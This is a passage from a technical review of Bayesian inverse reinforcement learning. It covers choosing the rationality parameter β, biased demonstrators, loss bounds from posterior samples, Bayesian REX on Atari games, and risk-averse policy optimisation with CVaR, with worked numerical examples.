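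Ghosal and colleagues' simulations give better support. They used gridworlds in which the reward depends on the colours of the squares, and calculated the posterior exactly over 1,000 candidate reward functions. The simulated people gave one of three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or a signal to stop a robot partway along its path. The program first estimated β from five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more pieces. When the feedback was very noisy, planning with the posterior mean lost much less value with the estimated β than with a default of 1, and about as little as with the true β. A default that was too low did much less harm.

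A test of QVIRL from August 2026 reached a similar result with a different method. It used four values of β that produced clearly different behaviour in gridworlds, from random to optimal. Demonstrations generated with each value were analysed under all four assumed values, which gave 16 combinations, each repeated with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. The test compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the truly optimal action. With little data, the learner matched the demonstrator best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. With more data, assuming the correct β mattered more, but overall a slight underestimate was still safer than an overestimate.

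The advantage of a wrong β with little data is surprising, because if the prior and the likelihood are both correct, no other β can give a better average log-probability for the demonstrator's next action than the true one. But this test measured a difference in probabilities, for which that guarantee does not hold, and QVIRL only approximates the posterior. The result is therefore useful advice for QVIRL users, but weaker evidence that an exact sampler should start from an underestimate of β.

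Setting β too low can also distort the inference. In Choi and Kim's chain, the prior outweighed an optimal demonstrator's choices when the observer assumed β = 1. Underestimating β is safe only when the prior is neutral about the decision in question.

### Choosing a value by hand

According to Ghosal and colleagues, earlier researchers usually either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose a fixed value by a rule of thumb. But the effect of setting β = 1 depends on the units of the reward. If x is 0.1 dollars per step, an agent with β = 1 takes the first branch 71% of the time. If the observer writes the same reward as 10 cents and keeps β = 1, the model predicts that the agent practically never makes a mistake.

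Jeon and colleagues interpret β in a way that can guide the choice of its value. Among all the ways an agent could choose options that are, on average, within ε of the best, the softmax has the highest entropy, and a larger ε corresponds to a lower β. At the fork with x = 0.5, the first branch is worth 4.5 more than the second. An agent who takes the wrong branch 10% of the time loses 0.45 on average, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.49. An agent who does so 1% of the time has β ≈ 1.02. An observer can therefore work out β from an estimate of a person's average loss, but must already know roughly how large the rewards are, because the loss is in units of reward.

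Another option is to repeat the analysis with several values of β and see which conclusions hold. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, for a language model that had to fetch a key and open a door on a 9 × 9 grid. They inferred a value for each state from 3,194 of the model's decisions, using a softmax with β = 1. They also trained separate programs to read the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activations. They then calculated the gap in value between each action and the best action under those beliefs. This gap fell from 0.467 for actions chosen without reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning, although the beliefs became less certain. Changing β altered the scale of the inferred values, but the gap still fell and uncertainty rose at every setting.

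The check is weaker than it looks, because the theory predicts most of this stability. Halving β roughly doubles the inferred values, and with them the gap both before and after reasoning. The uncertainty measure depends only on the beliefs, so β doesn't affect it. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so each set has its own scale. Part of the fall in the gap could come from a difference between the scales, which changing β in both conditions together would not reveal.

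### When behaviour can reveal β

An observer can find β itself only with outside information about the size of the rewards. Separate priors on β and the rewards are not enough, as the 2011 sampler's Gamma prior showed.

The most direct solution is to calibrate β. The observer tells a person what the rewards are, watches the person act, and picks the β that makes those actions most probable. Suppose the person knows that the first branch of the fork pays 0.2 per step and takes it eight times out of ten. Then 9 × 0.2 × β = ln 4, so β ≈ 0.77. If the same person later takes the first branch of a fork with an unknown reward six times out of ten, the observer can infer x ≈ 0.06. Ten choices give only a rough estimate, since seven correct choices would have given β ≈ 0.47 and nine would have given 1.22. Ten correct choices would have given no finite estimate, because a person who never makes a mistake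 could have any sufficiently high β.

Ghosal and colleagues tried calibration with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The program estimated β from the feedback on four of the functions and then inferred the fifth. The estimated β gave better results than β = 1 for demonstrations, where the controls were deliberately slippery, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because β also affects which kind is more informative. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were unreliable, and less informative when they were reliable. The approach assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as reliably as their own, and seven people are too few to establish how often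 that is true.

Without calibration, the observer needs to know at least one difference between rewards, such as a cash payment available in one state but not another. Fixing the sum of the rewards, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's Dirichlet prior does, only partly solves the problem. Suppose the branches of the fork give rewards of x and y per step, where x + y = 1 and neither is negative. If the agent takes the first branch 80% of the time over a very long record, then β(x − y) ≈ 0.154. The record fits a β of 0.154 with rewards of 1 and 0, or a β of 0.31 with rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. Any larger β also fits, with rewards that are closer together, so the record gives only a lower limit on β.

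Some models make an assumption that lets an observer separate β from the rewards. In the demonstration formula that Ghosal and colleagues print, people earn a bonus for choosing randomly, and the weight of that bonus doesn't change with β. Suppose every reward is zero, and one branch leads to two further options while the other leads to one. Ignoring discounting, the formula gives odds of 2^β in favour of the branch with two options, so the observer could work out β from those odds alone. This works only if people value having more options exactly as much as the formula assumes.

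When β is known, a demonstrator's mistakes can help an observer infer the size of the rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a gridworld in which two goals are worth either 1 each or 4 each. An optimal agent acts the same way in both cases, but a Boltzmann-rational agent makes fewer mistakes when the goals are worth more. They proved that in some one-state problems an optimal agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational agent's action probabilities identify it completely. However, the observer must know those probabilities exactly, and a short record gives only a rough estimate.

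### Mistakes that all point the same way

The softmax treats mistakes as random, so the worse of two actions is never the more likely one, but people often err in a consistent direction. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a small immediate reward over a larger later one nine times out of ten. Under the true reward function, every positive β gives that choice a probability below one half, so an observer with a fixed positive β will conclude that the later reward is small. If the observer first calibrates β on known rewards and sees the same pattern, the best estimate is β = 0, which avoids the false conclusion but means the observer learns nothing from the demonstrations.

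Chan and colleagues measured how much such biases harm reward inference. They simulated biased people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time, so that some, for example, planned only a few steps ahead and others overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The test used 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. Chan and colleagues calculated the exact posterior from 3, 15 or 30 steps and scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true candidate. Lower scores are better, and a uniform posterior scores about 4.2.

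When the observer assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10, the posterior was far worse than under the correct model of the bias. In some cases it was worse than the prior, so the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations. The high β, rather than the softmax itself, may have caused part of the harm, since the experiment did not fit β to the behaviour. A rough model of the bias was often good enough, and observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than those who assumed random mistakes.

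An observer who knows the bias exactly can learn more from a biased person than from an optimal one. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, the prior scored 1.39, where lower is better. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the posterior scored 1.38. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed, and this difference lowered the posterior's score to 0.69.

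Ghosal and colleagues then tested whether fitting β could make up for an unknown bias. Fitting β lowered the loss for short-sighted people and for people who judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not for optimists. The best-fitting β for a short-sighted person was nearly the same for every reward function, so a value from calibration carried over to new tasks, whereas the best-fitting β for an optimist varied widely. Even where fitting β helped, it often did much worse than using the correct model of the bias.

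### A separate β for each person or judgment

A single β gives careful and careless demonstrators the same weight, so Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's multitask model gives each demonstrator a separate β. If the demonstrators share the same rewards, the observer can learn the ratio between their β values without knowing the size of the rewards. Suppose Ann takes the better branch of a fork 19 times out of 20 and Ben takes it 12 times. Their log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41, so Ann's β is about seven times Ben's.

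The ratio matters when they disagree. At a second fork, Ann goes left three times and Ben goes right three times. With a shared β, their choices cancel, and the likelihood peaks where both branches have equal value. With a separate β for each, and Ann's set to 1, it peaks where going left is worth about 2.4 more. But this result depends on Ann and Ben having the same rewards. If Ben cares less than Ann about the first fork, his choices there don't show that he is careless, and the observer has no reason to give his choices at the second fork less weight.

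The same person can also be reliable about one question and not about another. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each individual judgment its own β. Their setting is the training of language models from human preferences, where a person compares two responses and a program learns a reward for each. The probability of preferring the first response is 1/(1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))). A second language model estimates the probability D that the preferred response reflects a cognitive bias, such as judging a detailed story to be more probable than a simpler one that contains it. The judgment then receives

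β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half, and k sets how sharply it drops.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They constructed the preferences, with three biased judgments for every correct one. After training with separate β values, the language model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. After training with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or with random values, it was correct only about 1.7% of the time.

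All the fixed values of β fail in the same way because changing β changes the size of the best-fitting reward difference but not its sign. If three out of four judgments favour the biased response, the difference is (ln 3)/β in favour of that response. The correct response can get the higher reward only if its judgment has more than three times the β of each biased one. With five biased judgments for every correct one, it needs more than five times the β, and the success rate fell to 53.5%.

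The improvement therefore depends on how well the second model recognises biases. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time.

This β also differs from the one in the 2007 likelihood because it depends on which response the person chose. Suppose the correct response is worth 2 more than the biased one, and a judgment receives β = 0.9 if it favours the correct response and 0.1 if it favours the biased one. The formula then gives the two possible judgments probabilities of 0.86 and 0.45, which add up to 1.31 rather than 1. The method is best understood as weighting evidence by how reliable the second model rates it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks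 paternalism. They defend it for biases that psychologists have documented in long-running experiments, where the questions have a correct answer. Matters of taste have no correct answer, and a low β could suppress a real preference.

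## From one reward estimate to the whole posterior, 2018 to 2026

Ramachandran and Amir disagreed with Choi and Kim about which single reward function to report, the posterior's mean or its peak. Either choice discards most of the information in the thousands of reward functions that a Markov chain produces. From 2018, researchers used the whole set of samples to estimate how badly a policy might perform and to find policies that do acceptably well under most of the plausible rewards.

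### A bound on policy loss

The loss of a policy depends on the true reward function, which the observer does not know. Brown and Niekum use posterior samples to work out how large the loss could plausibly be. Their method accepts any policy, including one that an engineer wrote by hand:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior with a Markov chain.
2. For each one, compute the policy loss.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
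4. Report a loss from far enough up the list.

The target is a quantile of the loss, such as the level that the loss stays below with 95% posterior probability. In finance, this is called the value at risk. With 1,000 samples, the natural estimate is the 950th smallest loss. That estimate could be too low by chance, so Brown and Niekum move up to larger sampled losses until they are 95% confident that the one they report is at least as high as the true quantile.

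Suppose, for example, that a robot always takes the second branch at the fork from the earlier sections, where the first branch gives x per step, the second gives 0, and γ = 0.9. It loses 9x if x is positive and nothing otherwise. Ten independent posterior samples of x are −0.05, −0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40, so the sorted losses are 0, 0, 0.18, 0.27, 0.45, 0.72, 0.90, 1.35, 1.80 and 3.60.

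The observer wants a bound on the 80% quantile. Each sampled loss has an 80% chance of falling below the true quantile. The j-th smallest loss is high enough if at most j − 1 of the samples fall below the quantile. With α = 0.8 and N = 10, the probability of this is

Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(N − i), summing over i from 0 to j − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N.

| Position in the list | Loss | Probability that it is high enough |
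|---|---|---|
| 8th | 1.35 | 32% |
| 9th | 1.80 | 62% |
| 10th | 3.60 | 89% |

The natural estimate, 1.35, is more likely than not to be too low, and even using the largest loss as the bound gives less than 95% confidence. The observer would need at least 14 independent samples to reach 95% confidence, or 59 to bound the 95% quantile. The chain in the background section would be too short for the 95% quantile, because its 10,000 samples were worth about 50 independent ones.

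The sum printed in Brown and Niekum's paper runs from 1 to j, which puts their bound one place too low in the sorted list of losses. The error hardly matters with 1,000 samples, where the formula selects the 961st loss instead of the 962nd. With 28 samples, the formula gives the largest loss as a 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile, but the actual confidence is only 76%.

### How tight and how reliable the bound is

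Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random gridworlds with eight kinds of terrain, using policies from an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng. The bound on the 95% quantile was at least as high as the true loss 98% of the time. On average, it exceeded the true loss by 0.94 after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. An earlier theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire exceeded the true loss by 143 and 48, respectively, and would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the new bound was after one.

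Syed and Schapire's bound holds whatever the true reward is, while the new one relies on the prior and the likelihood. In this test, the prior and the likelihood were both close to correct, because the true rewards came from the prior and the observer used a β of 100 for optimal demonstrators. When the demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time, a β of 50 made the new bound too low in many of the gridworlds. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds that were still tighter than a worst-case calculation.

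Brown and Niekum's driving simulation shows what the posterior adds to such a worst-case calculation. They compared three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. The worst-case method uses only the differences between each policy's feature totals and the demonstrator's.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on the loss | Bound from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
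| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case method ranks the safe driver last because that driver uses the lanes in different proportions from the demonstrator. The posterior assigns little probability to reward functions that weight lanes so heavily, since the demonstrator changed lanes at random but consistently avoided collisions.

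A robot can also use a bound of this kind to decide when it has enough demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot collects demonstrations until it is confident that its loss is small enough, or that it improves on a baseline policy by a chosen percentage. In a user study, robots reached the performance people asked for without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them.

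### Bayesian REX: learning from rankings

Brown and Niekum's method plans for every sample, which makes it impractical for tasks such as video games. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removed the planning by changing the data. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation or Bayesian REX, needs several recorded trajectories and a judgment of which is better in each pair. If τⱼ is better than τᵢ, that judgment has the likelihood

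exp(βR(τⱼ)) / [exp(βR(τᵢ)) + exp(βR(τⱼ))],

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. The likelihood of all the judgments is the product of these terms.

This likelihood compares two trajectories that have already happened, so the program only has to add up the rewards in each. It doesn't need Q*, unlike the 2007 likelihood.

Even that addition can be done in advance, because rewards in Bayesian REX are linear in the features, R(s) = w · φ(s). A trajectory's reward is therefore R(τ) = w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the sum of each feature along the trajectory. The program computes these sums once and stores them. With 12 trajectories and 64 features, evaluating a new w takes 768 multiplications and a comparison of 66 pairs. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. For the same games, the 2007 likelihood would require more than ten hours of training on a graphics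 processor for each sample, or over a century for 100,000.

The features come from a neural network trained on the same 12 trajectories to do several tasks, such as predicting which action led from one screen image to the next, how much time separates two images and which of two trajectories ranks higher. The program then freezes every layer but the last and samples only that layer's weights, w, scaled to length 1. The posterior therefore covers uncertainty about the weights but not about the features.

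Rankings can be better data than demonstrations. In 100 random 6 × 6 gridworlds, Bayesian REX learned from randomly generated trajectories ranked by the true reward. With 20 trajectories, its average policy loss was 0.006, slightly lower than the 0.009 of ordinary Bayesian IRL with 20 optimal demonstrations. With only two trajectories, which give a single comparison, its loss was 1.78, against 0.04 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. When both methods had only optimal demonstrations, and Bayesian REX ranked these above random trajectories, ordinary Bayesian IRL was clearly better with ten or more demonstrations.

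### Atari scores with the mean and the MAP reward

In five Atari games, Brown and colleagues gave the program 12 mediocre demonstrations ranked by score, but not the scores themselves. They drew 200,000 samples from the posterior, then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the posterior-mean reward and another on the MAP reward. The table shows each policy's average score over 30 plays. T-REX, an earlier method, uses the same kind of ranking likelihood but finds only a single reward function.

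| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

All ten policies trained on Bayesian REX rewards beat the best demonstration. A method that copies the demonstrator couldn't beat the best demonstration by much, but rankings show which play is better, and a reward learned from them can extrapolate to play better than any of the examples.

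The mean did far better than the MAP estimate in Enduro and moderately better in Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Breakout and Beam Rider, the differences are well within the variation between plays. Some tables in the paper's appendix have the mean and MAP columns the other way round. Separate evaluations of the policies agree with the scores above for four games, but in Beam Rider the mean scored higher, 5,737 to 5,283. Reinforcement learning can also give quite different results when repeated, and the paper does not report how much the scores vary between training runs. The results therefore give the mean some support but do not settle the older argument.

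### Catching policies that exploit the reward

The full posterior was more useful for detecting policies that score well under the learned reward without playing the game properly. Suppose a game has two features, points and seconds survived, and the observer considers the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally likely. The better of two demonstrators scores 4 points and survives 4 seconds, and the worse one scores 2 and survives 2. With β = 1, both weight vectors give this ranking a probability of 0.88, so they remain equally likely. The better demonstrator has a return of 4 under both. An idle player who scores nothing but survives 100 seconds has a return of 0 under the first and 100 under the second, so its average return is higher, at 50, but its lowest return is 0.

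In Beam Rider, similarly, a policy that never pressed a button scored zero but stayed alive until the emulator stopped the game. Its mean return under the posterior was 102.5, higher than the 57.6 of a partly trained policy that scored 2,587. The lower bound, taken at the 5% quantile, ranked the two policies correctly, with −1,557 for the idle policy and 31.5 for the partly trained one.

The same test failed in Seaquest. The idle policy's return at the 5% quantile was 842, while none of the four partly trained policies exceeded 26. Nearly all the sampled reward functions favoured long games, and a quantile can reflect only the risks present in the samples. Adding one ranked example of idle play corrected the order. In Breakout, the bound was too low instead. The policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401, but its 5% quantile was −370, well below the 1.0 for a policy that never released the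 ball. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the posterior left open whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good or bad. Adding one ranked trajectory from each of these two policies corrected their order.

A ranking likelihood favours a reward for survival when the better demonstrations are also longer, because adding a positive constant to every reward raises a trajectory's total in proportion to its length. In the 2007 likelihood, the constant cancels if the task never ends. In Space Invaders, a human player who hid behind a barrier and scored zero received a higher predicted return than one who shot at some of the aliens and scored 315. Comparing only the first 600 steps of each game reversed the order.

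### Planning for the worst tenth

Value at risk does not measure how large the losses are beyond its quantile. If one policy loses 1 in the worst 5% of cases and another loses 1,000, and neither loses anything otherwise, the 90% quantile of loss is zero for both. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages over the bad cases, so for returns, the CVaR at the 10% level is the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior. With 1,000 samples, the observer computes the policy's return under each sampled reward function and averages the lowest 100.

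Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, look for the policy that maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

At λ = 1, this gives the optimal policy for the posterior-mean reward. At λ = 0, only the worst cases count. The method, BROIL, can find the best policy efficiently because the CVaR of a return X can be written as

max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / q },

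where q is the fraction of bad cases, such as 0.1. The unknowns are σ and the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The return under every sampled reward function is linear in these visit counts, so the whole problem is a linear programme. BROIL solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, once the posterior samples were available. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous states and unknown transition probabilities, for which the linear programme isn't suitable.

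The mean-reward theorem concerns only average value, so it does not cover these policies. The worst tenth of reward functions can't be replaced by a single average reward function, because a different policy can have a different worst tenth.

At the fork, suppose x is 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. The mean of x is 0.4, so the first branch has an average value of 3.6 and the mean-reward policy takes it. But in the worst tenth of cases the first branch is worth −45, while the second is always worth 0. BROIL would choose the first branch over the second only if λ is above 0.93. If the observer instead knew that x was exactly 0.4, the mean reward would be the same, but the first branch would be better at every λ, so the mean reward alone can't determine the risk-averse choice.

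Risk-averse policies may also choose actions at random. If one branch is worth 9 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one, a coin toss has an expected return of 4.5 under both reward functions, whereas always taking the same branch returns 0 under one of them. The agent still gets 9 or 0 on any single visit, because CVaR over the posterior protects against being wrong about the reward but doesn't protect against bad luck in the environment.

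Brown and colleagues demonstrated this hedging on a factory machine that ages through four states. Leaving the machine alone costs little on average but carries a small chance of a very high cost. The mean-reward policy never replaces parts. With λ = 0 and CVaR over the worst 1%, the policy always replaces them in the last state and sometimes in the two before it. The worst 1% of 2,000 sampled reward functions is only 20, so an accurate answer needs a sampler that represents the tail of the posterior well.

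Their second example shows that the most cautious policy depends on how performance is measured. A single demonstration on a grid suggests that red squares are worse than white ones, but not by how much. The mean-reward policy takes a shortcut through red squares. A policy that maximises its worst-case return over the posterior also crosses a red square, because white squares may be penalised too and a detour uses more of them. If performance is instead measured as the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoids red squares entirely. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety, and that its policies may not match people's intuition about what is safe.

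### The 2026 comparison

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests the effect of such caution when the posterior is nearly exact. The researchers used the 100 random gridworlds described in the ValueWalk section. For each of three inference methods, they computed the mean-reward policy and a policy that maximises CVaR at the 10% level.

Returns are scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The last two columns average over ValueWalk's posterior samples for every method. These averages can exceed 100 because some sampled reward functions assign higher rewards than the true one.

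| Samples and policy | Return under the true reward | Average over the posterior | Worst tenth of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

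With ValueWalk's samples, the two policies' average results under the true reward differed by only 0.4. The standard errors are 1.8 and 1.3, so the real difference could be several points in either direction, and caution had no detectable effect on average.

The risk-averse policy's lead in the worst tenth, 62.1 against 59.9, is expected because the policy was chosen to maximise this number on these samples. It gains about 2 points in the bad cases and loses about 4 on average. The worst tenth is a tenth of the sampled reward functions in each gridworld, not the ten gridworlds in which the policy actually did worst, so the figures describe the observer's beliefs.

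The standard errors, taken over 100 gridworlds, imply that true returns had a standard deviation of about 18 for the mean-reward policy and 13 for the risk-averse one. Since the averages are almost equal and no policy can exceed 100, the risk-averse policy probably had fewer very poor results. The paper gives only averages and standard errors, so readers can't check this against the lowest returns.

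The gap may be small because these gridworlds allow few catastrophic errors. Under the prior, an unexplored square is slightly bad on average, so the mean-reward policy already tends to avoid it. The fork with a one-in-ten chance of −5 is a harsher test. The result shows that the mean-reward policy can be adequate when risks are mild and spread over many squares, but not how the two policies compare when rare errors lose a lot of reward.

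The quality of the samples mattered more than the choice between the mean-reward and risk-averse policies. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, using the risk-averse policy lowered the average over ValueWalk's samples by 17 points and raised the worst tenth by less than 1, probably because QVIRL represents the tails less accurately than the centre. AVRIL's mean-reward policy did worse than acting at random. Its risk-averse policy did much better, but still far worse than the others.

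### Guarantees for a learned policy

A bound on the loss can also determine when to stop requesting demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls a policy probably approximately correct (PAC) if the posterior probability of losing ε or more is at most δ. If both are 0.1, the loss must be below 0.1 with at least 90% probability. The program requests demonstrations where the expected information about its own mistakes is greatest, and stops when a policy meets this condition.

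The paper proves that the process ends, even though the demonstrator makes mistakes. As long as no policy meets the condition, there is some state in which one more observed action is expected to provide at least a fixed amount of information about which actions are wrong. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the expected number of queries is at most

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²],

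where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and h is the initial uncertainty, at most ln 3 × |S||A|(|A| − 1). Earlier theoretical results on the number of demonstrations needed had assumed a perfect demonstrator, for whom one look at each state reveals the best action.

The formula gives no practical estimate. With 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, it allows about 1.5 × 10¹² queries. In the paper's experiments on 16 random 10 × 10 gridworlds with two possible starting states, a variant of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the 0.1 target, on average, within 50 queries, each showing one action. Its average true loss was zero by then. In 8 × 8 gridworlds where the agent could start anywhere, an older method that queries the state with the highest value at risk did about as well.

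Like the 2018 bound, the guarantee is about the posterior. The theorem assumes that the observer knows β, and the experiments gave the program the correct value. The program also uses a limited number of samples to estimate the probability of a loss of ε or more. By the quantile calculation above, 95% confidence that this probability is below 10% requires at least 29 independent samples, even if none has a loss that large.
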